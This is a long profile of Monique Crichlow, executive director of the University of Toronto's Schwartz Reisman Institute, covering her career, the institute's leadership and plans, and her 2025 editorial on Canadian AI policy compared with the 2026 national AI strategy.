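# Monique Crichlow, executive director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society

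## Who is Monique Crichlow, and what does she do at the Schwartz Reisman Institute?

Monique Crichlow is executive director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society (SRI), a University of Toronto research body that studies how artificial intelligence and other new technologies affect society. She has held the post since early 2022. SRI's web page on its leaders, *Who We Are*, still listed her as executive director in April 2026.

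The executive director is a senior staff member. Crichlow manages strategy, operations and partnerships, while a professor with the separate title of director leads the institute academically. SRI has had three directors during her time there: Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and strategic management; Kelly Lyons, a professor of information, who was interim director; and David Lie, a computer security researcher, who has been director since July 2024.

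### What the institute is and does

The University of Toronto set up SRI in 2019 with money from the Canadian business couple Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman. Schwartz founded the private equity firm Onex, and Reisman founded the bookseller Indigo. Their foundation gave $100 million, then the largest donation in the university's history, according to U of T News' *Landmark $100-million gift to the University of Toronto*. Part of the gift was for launching the institute, and the rest was for a 750,000-square-foot building for AI scientists, biomedical researchers and start-ups.

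The Schwartz Reisman Institute's founding mission was to explore and address the ethical and social implications of AI and other emerging technologies. In its *Strategic Plan 2021–2024* (2021), the institute asked how to build technology, law and regulation that would keep AI in line with human goals and values, and how to stop existing law from blocking useful AI for no good reason. For example, it asked why machine learning engineers need no licence when civil engineers do, and complained that data rules from before the digitisation of medicine make it hard to pool health records for research.

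Most of SRI's research comes from professors who keep their posts in the university's departments. Some serve as research leads, who run their own projects and help shape the institute's programme. The eight research leads for 2025–26 had projects on trust, teaching, AI agents, democratic fairness and relations between people and machines. SRI also runs a seminar series and a one-year fellowship for graduate students. The fellowship's stipend was $7,500 in the 2026 call, and there are fifteen fellows for 2026–27.

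The Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI) also advises governments. In 2026, its news page, *What's Happening*, reported on a submission to a federal consultation on AI transparency. The submission contained nine recommendations and drew on 20 researchers in computer science, law, psychology, economics and philosophy. SRI has issued a policy brief on how Canada could regulate chatbots that offer therapy.

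SRI has more recently begun working on public education, and in August 2026 it appointed Kaitlyn Regehr, who studies digital culture at University College London, to lead a campaign on how AI affects children and young people. Under *Meet the Moment*, a set of University of Toronto commitments from 2026, SRI and the Rotman School of Management are also to study the human side of adopting existing AI tools, including what it means for the workforce.

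### How the executive director's job differs from the director's

The director is a professor who serves for a fixed term. The fullest public description of the job is in *Appointment of Professor Gillian Hadfield as Director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute* (Goel and Regehr, 2019), an announcement by the two vice-presidents to whom Hadfield reported. She would provide leadership and mentorship for all of SRI's activities, recruit its fellows, develop programmes and build partnerships across the university. Her duties also included "operational and financial stewardship", so the first director was formally responsible for running the institute as well as for its scholarship.

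By 2022 the executive director handled much of the practical side of running the Schwartz Reisman Institute. When the institute announced Crichlow's appointment, it gave her "primary responsibility for strategic operations and engagement across the research ecosystem". She was also to develop and run programmes that served the institute's mission, and to scale it up to meet its global ambitions. Hadfield said in the announcement that Crichlow's experience with technology and public service would help the institute engage stakeholders and grow. The announcement names no predecessor, so it is unclear whether anyone held the job before her.

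In April 2026, the leadership page said that Crichlow oversees strategy, operations, partnerships and an interdisciplinary team that works on the social effects of technologies like AI. It also called her a champion of "financial sustainability and stakeholder engagement". The 2022 description mentioned strategic operations but did not list strategy as a separate duty or mention the team. It presented growth as a main task, while the 2026 page mentioned it in a general remark about her role.

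This is only weak evidence that she moved from carrying out programmes to overseeing the people who do. Both texts are promotional, and neither gives the size of the team or the budget, so the job may have changed less than the wording. The newer wording was in use by March 2025, when it appeared in a University of Toronto biography. It also appears in *Monique Crichlow*, a biography from the Wellesley Institute, where she is a board member. The three biographies are so alike that they probably come from one text, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

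The director's duties in 2019 and the executive director's in 2026 both include partnerships, so the two jobs overlap. The division is clearer on research. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Eight research leads drive SRI's mission forward with new projects*, Lie said that the research leads, who are all academics, "set the direction for the Institute". A 2024 Institute leadership page also suggests this division. It lists academic fields such as political science or computer security beside most professors' names, while Crichlow's entry reads "strategic management, public policy, data governance, privacy and trusted research infrastructure", which is closer to a manager's areas of expertise.

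Under the terms of reference in the 2021 plan, a Council of Deans gives final approval to SRI's strategy and budget and appoints the director. The university's president chooses the council's members, and either the president or a vice-president chairs it.

Crichlow also represents the institute in public. ENS-PSL's *Monique Crichlow*, a speaker page from a Paris university, lists her for SRI's 2025 conference session on building trust in AI. She also signs opinion pieces with her SRI title.

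### Changes in the leadership around her

Hadfield became SRI's first director in July 2019, for a term due to end on June 30, 2024. She stepped down as director in December 2023 but kept the Schwartz Reisman Chair, the professorship that went with the post, for the rest of the term. Lyons, who had been an associate director, took over as interim director on January 1, 2024, according to the institute.

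Lie, one of SRI's research leads since 2019, followed as director on July 1, 2024, for a four-year term ending in mid-2028. He was still director on August 31, 2026, when SRI quoted him in its announcement about Kaitlyn Regehr. His best-known research led to processors that can shield a program and its data from the rest of the computer. When he took over as director, he emphasized AI safety, the research and policy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems. In *Advancing AI Safety as Director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute*, a note dated July 2, 2024, Lie (2024) wrote that he looked forward to working with the whole institute to improve understanding and awareness of the subject.

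Two other appointments pushed in the same direction. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Lie appointed Director of SRI* (2024) also named the computer scientists David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse as Schwartz Reisman Chairs, with five-year terms from July 1, 2024. Where Hadfield had held a single chair, there were now two, and both went to AI safety researchers:

- Duvenaud works on evaluating future AI systems, on reducing catastrophic risks from them, and on the governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. In spring 2026 he helped to run a workshop in Berkeley on what kind of society might follow AGI, and whether it would be stable.
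- Grosse applies the theory of deep learning, the method behind most current AI, to the safety of AI systems and to alignment, the problem of getting them to do what people intend. Part of his work is on tracing a model's behaviour back to the data that shaped it.

Both men were working with the AI company Anthropic when SRI appointed them. By April 2026 Duvenaud had recently finished a long sabbatical there, and Grosse was on the technical staff of its alignment team. SRI's two chairs therefore know a leading AI developer well, and also have ties to a company in the field the institute studies.

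Crichlow's documented role in these appointments was to comment on them. In the 2024 announcement, she said "it couldn't be a better time" to bring in Duvenaud and Grosse, and mentioned the Canadian government's plan for an AI safety institute and a new American programme for testing AI. She added that Lie's expertise would be crucial for protecting advanced systems from attacks and data breaches. The Council of Deans was responsible for choosing the director, and the announcement does not mention Crichlow being involved.

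Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at Toronto and one of the founders of deep learning, has been connected with SRI since its beginnings. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He welcomed the Schwartz and Reisman gift when the university announced it, and by June 2024 he was on SRI's Advisory Board, a group of outside experts who advise on strategy. In March 2026 the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Advisory Board* page still listed him and Heather Reisman among the 2024–26 members. In April 2026 the leadership page listed him first, as "Strategic Advisor", without a start date or a description of the role. Later that year SRI appointed a new Advisory Board and its first Scientific Advisory Committee.

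### The two strategic plans

SRI has had two strategic plans since its founding. The first covered 2021 to 2024 and carries the date June 15, 2021, some months before Crichlow arrived. It had four objectives:

- more research that crosses disciplines
- new fields of study, such as computational ethics and cooperative AI
- new ways of regulating powerful technologies
- "AI for social good", which meant directing the technology towards people whom markets serve badly

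The regulatory objective was the most distinctive. SRI thought that legislation alone could not keep up with AI, and it wanted independent organisations to build tools for checking AI systems, under democratic oversight. It also wanted "regulatory markets", in which private firms with technical knowledge would do more of the certifying and auditing. SRI would measure its success on this objective by how many of its designs governments, companies or civil society groups adopted or tried, though it expected this to take five to seven years.

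The agreement with the donors set other targets. Scholars affiliated with SRI were to produce 50 papers and a book each year within the first three years. They were to bring in at least $1 million a year in grants and other outside funding by the third year, $1.5 million by the end of the sixth and $2 million by the end of the tenth. The number of affiliated scholars was to double from 25 to 50 over ten years. Since SRI began in 2019, the ten-year targets are due around 2029, after the second plan has ended.

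That second plan covers 2025 to 2028. An earlier 2026 copy of the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's Happening* lists the plan's three central subjects as safe AI systems, data integrity and the social impacts of technology. Interdisciplinary research is still a priority, as are influence on policy and leadership in AI governance (the laws, standards and institutions that guide how people build and use AI).

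The largest change is in how SRI organises its aims. The 2021 objectives were mostly ways of working and could have covered a project on almost any technology. The new plan is organised around narrower subjects, with safety first. This suits an institute that had just given both its chairs to safety researchers and its directorship to a security expert, but SRI's interest in safety was older. It already had a monthly AI safety discussion group in 2021, and half of the first plan's central question was about keeping AI aligned with human values. Data was an old concern too, and Lie had worked for years with the law professor Lisa Austin on privacy and data sharing. In 2021 SRI also expected to expand into powerful biotechnologies in its second five years, but these are not among the new plan's headline subjects.

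Crichlow was executive director when SRI released the second plan, and her listed duties by then included strategy, so she probably had a hand in it. However, SRI's summary does not credit any individual, and her contribution to the shift towards safety is unknown.

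## What did she study, and where did she work before 2022?

Crichlow trained in politics and health administration. Before 2022, she worked for Compute Ontario and then Indoc Research, two Canadian non-profits that help scientists with computing and data. Her biographies give the order of these jobs but no dates, so the timing must come from reports and articles that name her.

### Education and certifications

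Crichlow has a bachelor's degree in political science from Glendon College, part of York University in Toronto. Her master's, in health administration, is from the University of Regina's Johnson-Shoyama School of Public Policy. Her biographies don't include the year of either degree.

She also has three professional certifications, according to the Wellesley Institute:

- **Project Management Professional**, from the Project Management Institute. Candidates need several years' experience of leading projects and must pass an exam on planning work, managing teams and handling risk.
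- **Certified Healthcare Executive**, from the Canadian College of Health Leaders. The college assesses managers against a Canadian framework of leadership skills, which include building coalitions and changing how a health system works.
- **Lean Six Sigma Green Belt**. Lean is a method for cutting wasted time and effort out of a process, and Six Sigma uses statistics to reduce errors. A green belt is a middle level, for people who run improvement projects alongside their main job. Many organisations issue green belts, to differing standards, and it is unclear which one certified Crichlow.

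A Wellesley Institute biography from her time at Indoc lists all three qualifications, so she had them before she joined SRI. They are in running projects and organisations, and she has no listed degree in computing or law.

### The gap before Compute Ontario

The first employer listed in her biographies from the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the Wellesley Institute, the University of Toronto and conference organisers is Compute Ontario. None of them lists a hospital, health agency or health ministry as an employer, although her master's degree and health leadership certificate both suggest an early career in health care. The Schwartz Reisman Institute also described her as "at the forefront of technological innovation in healthcare and the public sector" when it appointed her.

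The older Wellesley Institute biography gives the most detail about her earlier work. It describes a career spent on "transformational projects in the public sector", with a focus on policy, digital strategy, programme planning, evaluation and customer experience. That description could equally fit a health manager, a civil servant or a consultant.

She may have had a health job that nobody has named publicly, or SRI may have been counting the health data projects at Compute Ontario. The certificate makes an earlier health job fairly likely, since people outside the field have little reason to get one. A later speaker biography from the University of Toronto Mississauga reuses much of SRI's wording but omits the reference to healthcare, perhaps only because it was edited for a different audience.

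According to SRI's announcement, by early 2022 she had spent "the last six years" promoting advanced research technologies, which would take that work back to about 2016. The same figure appears in the Mississauga biography, but she was already executive director by then, so only the announcement is useful for dating the work.

### Compute Ontario

Compute Ontario coordinates the supercomputers, storage, software and support staff that academic research relies on. It began in 2014, according to NCSA, an American supercomputing centre that became its partner. The machines belong to groups of universities and hospitals, such as SciNet, which the University of Toronto leads, and SHARCNET, a network of 19 universities and colleges. Compute Ontario helps these groups plan together and makes their case to the governments that pay for the equipment.

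The organisation was small when Crichlow worked there. In *HPC in Ontario* (2018), its chief technology officer, Chris Loken, put its staff at the equivalent of 5.5 full-time people. The province had promised it up to $8.5 million for the six years to March 2021. In the last full year before the pandemic, it spent about $1.56 million, 72% of it on salaries and benefits, according to Compute Ontario's *2019–2020 Annual Report* (2021). It mostly produced advice, events and reports. That year it took part in more than thirty events and published ten reports.

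Crichlow's job title at Compute Ontario varies between documents. She was "Director Policy & Strategy Development" in October 2018, when she and Loken wrote about national research computing policy in *Policy Considerations Towards Converged HPC-AI Platforms* (Crichlow and Loken, 2018), and also in November 2019. An undated speaker biography from the events organiser SiberX lists her as director of strategic initiatives and partnerships. That was probably her last post there, since it is closer to SRI's later summary that she "led strategic initiatives". She worked at Compute Ontario from at least October 2018 to November 2019, and may have joined as early as 2016 if the six years in SRI's announcement began with this job.

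#### The smart cities project

Her best-documented work there was a year-long study of smart cities, which use sensors and software to run services like traffic lights, parking and energy supply. The Ontario government paid Compute Ontario and ORION, the province's high-speed network for research and education, to find out who should control the data these cities collect. The two organisations reviewed projects around the world, set up a ten-member advisory committee and supported three test cases on health data, personal travel data and open technical standards.

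They also held a workshop for about 125 people in Kitchener on March 28, 2019. Makris (2019), in *Smart Cities Governance Lab*, named Crichlow as one of seven contributors to the workshop report. The participants examined three existing schemes:

- Pittsburgh's principles for companies that test self-driving cars
- a Silicon Valley trust that holds records about young people at risk
- a Barcelona project that gives residents control over data from local sensors

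They liked the narrow purpose of the Silicon Valley trust but worried about its running costs. One speaker, Sean McDonald of the firm Digital Public, told them that trusts for city data were not ready because the law had not yet settled who owned the data and who was accountable for it.

In a data trust, which is modelled on a legal trust, someone hands control of data to a trustee, who manages it for a stated purpose on behalf of others. In the project's final report, *The Future of Ontario's Data* (Compute Ontario and ORION, 2019), the team judged this the most promising way to govern city data. Crichlow and David Castle, a professor of public administration at the University of Victoria, were more cautious in *Examining the role of data trusts in smart cities* (2019), published the same month. They pointed out that many data trusts are not true legal trusts. For example, the trustee may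 be able to change the purpose without every beneficiary's agreement, which makes the arrangement more flexible but removes a protection. They thought it was too early to know whether data trusts would work, because so few were operating.

As director of policy, Crichlow was the obvious person to lead Compute Ontario's side of a policy study, since its other two team members were a policy analyst and the chief technology officer. Her name comes first in the final report's list of five team members, but this is weak evidence that she led the project, because the list puts Compute Ontario before ORION and is alphabetical within each organisation.

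The study led to three more workshops on data trusts, in Toronto, Guelph and Ottawa, with over 100 participants in total. A manager on loan from ICES, an Ontario institute that analyses health records, led the workshops. Compute Ontario concluded from the smart cities work that no single approach suits every case, and produced a set of options for different kinds of data partnership.

#### Health data and other work

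Compute Ontario also helped lead the Health Artificial Intelligence Data Analysis Platform. Its partners were ICES, the hospital computing group HPC4Health and the Vector Institute, a Toronto centre for AI research. According to Crichlow and Loken, the platform put Ontario's long-running health records on computers built for both large simulations and AI, so that researchers from several organisations could work on the records. Of the projects at her earlier employers, this is the closest to both AI and health care. Her article shows that she knew the project well but does not describe her role in it.

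Compute Ontario did other policy work while she was there. It commissioned a study of the province's highly skilled workers, which found that 83% were men. It also advised on the design of a new national body for research computing. Its policy team supported a student who did a study for the provincial infrastructure ministry on the effects of internet access. The student found that ministries had trouble sharing data with each other. The annual report doesn't credit these projects to individuals, but the office had only about six people, so as director of policy she probably contributed to most of them.

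### Indoc Research

Crichlow then became director of strategic engagement and partnerships at Indoc Research, a non-profit that builds custom computing platforms and software for researchers and supports the people who use them. Compute Ontario had mainly coordinated and advised, so the move brought her closer to the development of research tools, although her own role still focused on relationships with other organisations.

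The only description of her work there is one sentence in the older Wellesley Institute biography. Crichlow worked to "engage partners in initiatives" that helped Indoc carry out its mandate. This could mean finding research groups to use its platforms, negotiating joint projects or seeking funders. The biography doesn't name any partner or project.

She was still at Compute Ontario in November 2019, and Indoc was her most recent employer when SRI appointed her in early 2022. So she spent at most about 27 months at Indoc, and may have spent much less.

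### Her outside roles in 2022

SRI's announcement listed three roles outside her main job. Later sources confirm only one, her seat on the board of the Wellesley Institute, a Toronto research organisation concerned with health and urban policy. The board draws members from business, universities, health care and community groups, according to the institute's *Governance and leadership* page. Crichlow's older biography at the institute gives her job as Indoc, so she joined the board while she still worked there. The institute still listed her in March 2026, so she has been on the board for more than four years.

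Her role at CODATA, an international committee that promotes good management and sharing of research data, is less clear. Countries take part through national committees, and SRI called Crichlow the chair of Canada's. That committee, the main contact between CODATA and Canadian researchers, first met in December 2020 with sponsorship from the National Research Council, the federal government's main research organisation. However, a CODATA page last updated on December 14, 2021, seven weeks before SRI's announcement, listed Ernie Boyko as the committee's interim chair.

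Boyko was only an interim chair, so Crichlow may have taken over during those weeks, or the page may have been out of date. Her later University of Toronto biographies don't mention CODATA, so it is unclear when she started or stopped being chair.

In her third role, Crichlow advised the AI Hub at Durham College, east of Toronto. The hub helps companies work out whether AI would be useful to them and runs research projects with them. According to Durham College's *AI Hub* page, the hub has more than 30 projects under way, with partners in every province. Durham College's *Leading the way with AI* explains that students can also get experience on these projects. SRI's announcement is the only evidence for Crichlow's role there, and it doesn't give her duties or dates.

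### The appointment in 2022

SRI most likely announced Crichlow's appointment on February 2, 2022. SRI's own copy of the announcement is undated, but Canadian Healthcare Technology's *New executive director at Schwartz Reisman Institute* (2022) has that date and reprints the announcement almost word for word, including the phrase "Today, SRI appointed". The trade publication could have reprinted the text a day or more late without changing "today". Neither version gives the day she started work.

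Hadfield cited work with outside groups and the institute's growth as her reasons for welcoming Crichlow. The announcement also mentioned Crichlow's skills in policy development, strategic planning and government relations.

Her record supports the first reason well. At Compute Ontario she worked for a small central office that had to win the cooperation of universities, hospitals and governments it didn't control. SRI is in a similar position, because most of its researchers are professors in other departments. For the smart cities project, her team also had to bring together mayors, privacy officers, companies and academics on a question about technology and public trust, which is close to SRI's own subject.

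There is less public evidence for the second reason. Compute Ontario's spending was flat in the years with available figures, at $1.59 million in 2018–19 and $1.56 million in 2019–20, and no comparable figures are public for Indoc during her time there. A later University of Toronto biography includes praise for her ability to "scale organizations", but no example from before SRI. She may well have built up a team or a programme in an earlier job, perhaps in the health career missing from her biographies.

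## What has she argued in public about AI?

Crichlow made her main published argument about AI in a short editorial, *AI and digital innovation needs science too* (2025), on the website of the Canadian Science Policy Centre, a non-profit that brings researchers and policymakers together. She wrote it after Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister of artificial intelligence. She greeted the new post with "cautious optimism" but worried that the government saw AI mainly as a source of economic growth and was overlooking the science behind it.

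### The editorial's argument

Crichlow begins by noting that Canada was the first country to launch a national AI strategy and that Geoffrey Hinton had recently won a Nobel Prize. She credits this success to fundamental science, meaning research driven by curiosity rather than an immediate product. She says today's AI models came out of decades of work, much of it at places like the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and CIFAR, a Canadian organisation that funds long-term research.

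The description of the new minister's portfolio did not include the word "science", and the early emphasis was on industry, adoption (the uptake of existing AI tools) and growth. Crichlow then asked whether Canada risked chasing short-term gains from AI while neglecting the research that had made it possible.

Third, Crichlow says AI could deepen inequality, automate people's work or weaken democratic institutions through chains of effects that are hard to predict. Researchers were also debating whether future systems could harm humanity as a whole, though she gives no view on how likely that is. She argues that such debates are normal, because scientists have always had to deal with uncertainty, look for consensus and plan for different scenarios. She therefore sees questions about "risk, restraint, and guardrails" as part of innovation. Answering them also takes people from outside computer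 science, and she gives SRI as an example of bringing different fields together.

Crichlow thought governments were turning towards acceleration, adoption and productivity. She saw signs of this in the international AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and in the British government's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. She called these goals important but not the only ones, and concluded that Canada must invest in science and "societal structures" as well as in technology and industry.

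The British example is the weaker of the two, because security is a different priority from adoption and Britain kept funding basic safety research after the name change. In July 2025, Canada announced that it was joining the UK in funding research on AI alignment (Government of Canada, 2025).

A minister's job description is also weak evidence of what a government will do. In Toronto Life's *I was such a nerd*, an interviewer asked Solomon whether his role was to digitise government and encourage companies to adopt AI, and he replied that this was "partly right". He told Guly, in *Universities ‘absolutely vital’ to Canada’s AI strategy, minister says*, that universities were essential to the government's plans. His statements don't prove what the government will do either, but they suggest that it had not forgotten research.

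The argument about risk also has a gap. If debate about danger is a normal part of science, that is a good reason to fund the research and listen to it, but it doesn't show that any particular guardrail is worth having. That depends on what the guardrail would prevent and what its drawbacks would be. Crichlow also has a possible conflict of interest, since she helps run a research institute that could benefit from the kind of spending she recommends, though that doesn't make her wrong.

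### When she wrote it

The editorial is dated December 2025 on its web page, but Crichlow probably wrote it in the second half of May. She treats Carney's cabinet as news and looks ahead to "upcoming ministerial mandate letters", in which the prime minister sets out ministers' priorities. Carney announced the cabinet on May 13, 2025, according to Queen's University's *Available Expert* (2025). By May 28 he had issued a single letter to all his ministers, according to Research Money's *The Short Report* (2025).

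That leaves about two weeks. She may have written the editorial a little later if she still expected separate letters, but she is very unlikely to have written it in December. The Canadian Science Policy Centre lists ten editorials in the series with the same December date, on subjects as varied as dementia and pollution data, so it may have posted a batch of older pieces together. No earlier publication of Crichlow's editorial has been found.

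Crichlow wrote her editorial in May 2025, in response to a new job title and a few early statements. By December the government had joined the British alignment programme, held a national consultation on AI and announced a $1.7 billion plan to attract talent. The editorial came before these policies, so their absence from it doesn't show what she thinks of them.

### The case for putting adoption first

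People who want Canada to concentrate on adoption often accept Crichlow's account of AI's history. In *AI Is Not Rocket Science* (2025), Leyton-Brown, Heeren and five other computer scientists at the University of British Columbia trace modern AI to three academics at Canadian universities: Hinton in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Rich Sutton in Alberta. They describe Canada as a recognised leader in AI research, but their proposals focus on achieving "liftoff" in adoption.

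The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) contains the figures for this case. Only 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Among small and medium-sized firms, the share was about 8%, compared with 18% in France, 26% in Germany and 29% to 42% in the leading Nordic countries. Nearly 70% of start-ups led by Canadians end up headquartered abroad, so other countries get much of the benefit of Canadian research.

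The Prime Minister's Office (2026) argued that slow adoption could undermine public trust, drive talent and start-ups out of the country and leave important parts of the industry under foreign control. Louis Tetu, executive chairman of the software company Coveo and a member of the government's AI task force, said in CFA's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* that "the more you use something, the more you can improve it."

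Some critics have also blamed earlier attempts at regulation. Geist (2025), a law professor at the University of Ottawa who was probably writing in the same month as Crichlow, argued that the Trudeau government had combined billions in spending promises with "ill-considered legislation that was out of step with global trends". In his view, this confused AI companies, frustrated civil society groups and put Canada at risk of being left behind. His complaint was about bad law and incoherent policy, so someone who shared it could still support Crichlow's call for "thoughtful governance".

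The adoption figures are evidence against the idea that good science will benefit the public by itself. Canada has been strong in AI research for decades, but its businesses have been slow to use the results. But the figures don't show that spending less on science would help. If Crichlow is right that today's AI rests on decades of research, the damage from a cut might not appear until many years after a government had claimed credit for higher adoption.

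The survey evidence on trust is mixed. In a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems and 44th on AI training and literacy. If distrust is holding people back, work on safety could increase adoption. But 78% of the firms that hadn't adopted AI told Statistics Canada that they didn't see how it would benefit their goods or services. Better guardrails would do little to persuade a firm that has no use for AI. The government calls low trust and low literacy "the binding constraints" on adoption. That is hard to reconcile with the firms' answer, unless most of them haven't learned what AI can do.

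### What the 2026 strategy funds

Carney launched the new national strategy, AI for All, at Toronto General Hospital on June 4, 2026, about a year after Crichlow wrote. It contains $2.3 billion in spending (Riehl, 2026, *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending*).

She was largely right about the framing. The strategy is based on the claim that "adoption will drive AI's benefits for Canadians", and its main target is to raise business use of AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. The Government of Canada's *Overview of Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* describes research leadership as already achieved, and the challenge now as turning it into "real benefits".

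Research still received a good deal of money. The figures for the main commitments below come from the strategy, except the one for the three national AI institutes, which comes from Carney's launch speech, published by the Prime Minister's Office.

| Purpose | Measure | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Expanding the national AI institutes in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton | Nearly $350 million |
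| Research | More Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, who are researchers with long-term funding | From 130 to nearly 200 |
| Commercialisation | Programmes at the three institutes, including support for founders | $130 million |
| Safety | Expanding the Canadian AI Safety Institute | $50 million |
| Adoption | Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative | $500 million |
| Adoption | Business Development Bank financing for smaller firms that want AI tools | $500 million |
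| Computing | Affordable Canadian computing power for smaller firms | $700 million |
| Health | First "AI mission", to improve care | $200 million |
| Company growth | Fund that can buy stakes in AI firms | $500 million |

These sums come to more than $2.3 billion, so some must overlap or fall outside the total. The number of new chairs is also uncertain. University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* gives the current number as 143, which would make the increase about 57, but Swensrude (2026), in *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*, reports about 70 new positions.

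Research leaders were pleased with the strategy. Stephen Toope, the head of CIFAR, said it affirmed that research and talent "remain the primary engine of Canada's technological future". CIFAR runs the chairs programme, so he had reason to welcome the announcement. A year earlier, Crichlow had likewise called science the engine that drives AI.

It is less clear how much of this money will go to fundamental science. The government's examples of good research are an AI note-taker for emergency doctors, better cancer detection and a fact-checking assistant for journalists. It also wants the national institutes to turn more of their discoveries into Canadian companies. The new chairs may still do curiosity-driven work, but the government mostly justifies the spending by its benefits to businesses and public services.

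The government's strategy adopted less of the social side of Crichlow's argument. The government plans to track AI's effects on society and jobs through Statistics Canada, but the strategy has no fund for research on those effects comparable in size to the funding for the AI institutes. David Hornsby, a vice-provost at Carleton University, told University Affairs that he would have liked more recognition of the need for human decision-making.

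The $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute is about 2% of the headline total and a tenth as much as the regional initiative will get. It will pay for tracking new risks, technical research and evaluations of AI models. The government also says it will support Canadian research on large AI models designed for safety. One of its examples is LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design.

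Most of the legal protections were still promises when Carney launched the strategy. The government said it would introduce new privacy and online safety laws, work on ways to mark AI-generated content, and create a certificate for trustworthy products. Riehl found few details on the privacy rules, and some critics in CFA's report said the strategy lacked safety guardrails.

The government agrees with Crichlow that safety and innovation can go together, but for a different reason. It wants people to trust AI so that they will use it, while she sees questions about risk as part of science, whether or not the answers encourage people to use AI. The two views would diverge if researchers found a danger that justified slowing adoption.

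The argument over science's share of public money continued with the federal budget of November 5, 2026. The budget proposed financial backing for 500 megawatts of computing capacity in Canada and money for digital regulation and AI governance, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026). In *Budget 2026*, for the advocacy group Evidence for Democracy, Bains (2026) wrote that the budget made targeted investments in science but left "big questions" about the future of Canadian research.

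### What the editorial leaves unspecified

Crichlow doesn't say in her editorial how much Canada should spend on science, how it should divide money between research and adoption, or which programmes the government should expand or cut. She proposes no law, regulator or penalty for companies that cause harm, and "societal structures" could mean anything from courts to schools. This is partly because the piece is short and she wrote it before the government had a detailed plan to criticise. But readers can't tell from the editorial whether nearly $350 million for the AI institutes would satisfy her, or whether she would think $50 million for safety far too little.

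It would be a mistake to fill these gaps with her colleagues' ideas. Gillian Hadfield, SRI's director when Crichlow arrived, has argued for licensed private regulators, the "regulatory markets" in the institute's first strategic plan. Under her proposal:

1. The government decides what results it wants, such as a limit on how often a system causes a certain kind of harm.
2. It licenses private firms to work out how to achieve those results.
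3. AI companies must buy oversight from one of the licensed firms.
4. The government checks the results and can take away a firm's licence.

Supporters hope private regulators would bring in technical skill that governments lack. The danger is that these regulators would go easy on the companies that pay them.

Crichlow doesn't mention private regulators or licences in her editorial. Her phrase "thoughtful governance" could describe Hadfield's plan, a traditional public regulator or voluntary standards. She may well support Hadfield's plan, but her job at an institute that promoted it is not evidence that she does.

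### Talks and shorter remarks

Crichlow's other known remarks on AI add little detail. When SRI appointed her in 2022, she spoke about human-centred AI, which usually means designing systems around people's needs and keeping people in control. Few people in the field would object to that goal, and it doesn't specify what governments should require of companies.

SRI listed Crichlow as a speaker at its Paris session on trust in AI, held on February 11, 2025, the second day of the AI Action Summit. She was therefore probably in the city during the summit, which she later criticised. She has also given a seminar called "Responsible AI" at the University of Toronto Mississauga.

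The speaker pages for these two events describe her career but not her argument, and the event titles give little indication of it. A talk on trust might be about persuading people to rely on AI or about making AI safe enough to deserve their trust, and "responsible AI" can cover anything from tests for bias to legal liability.
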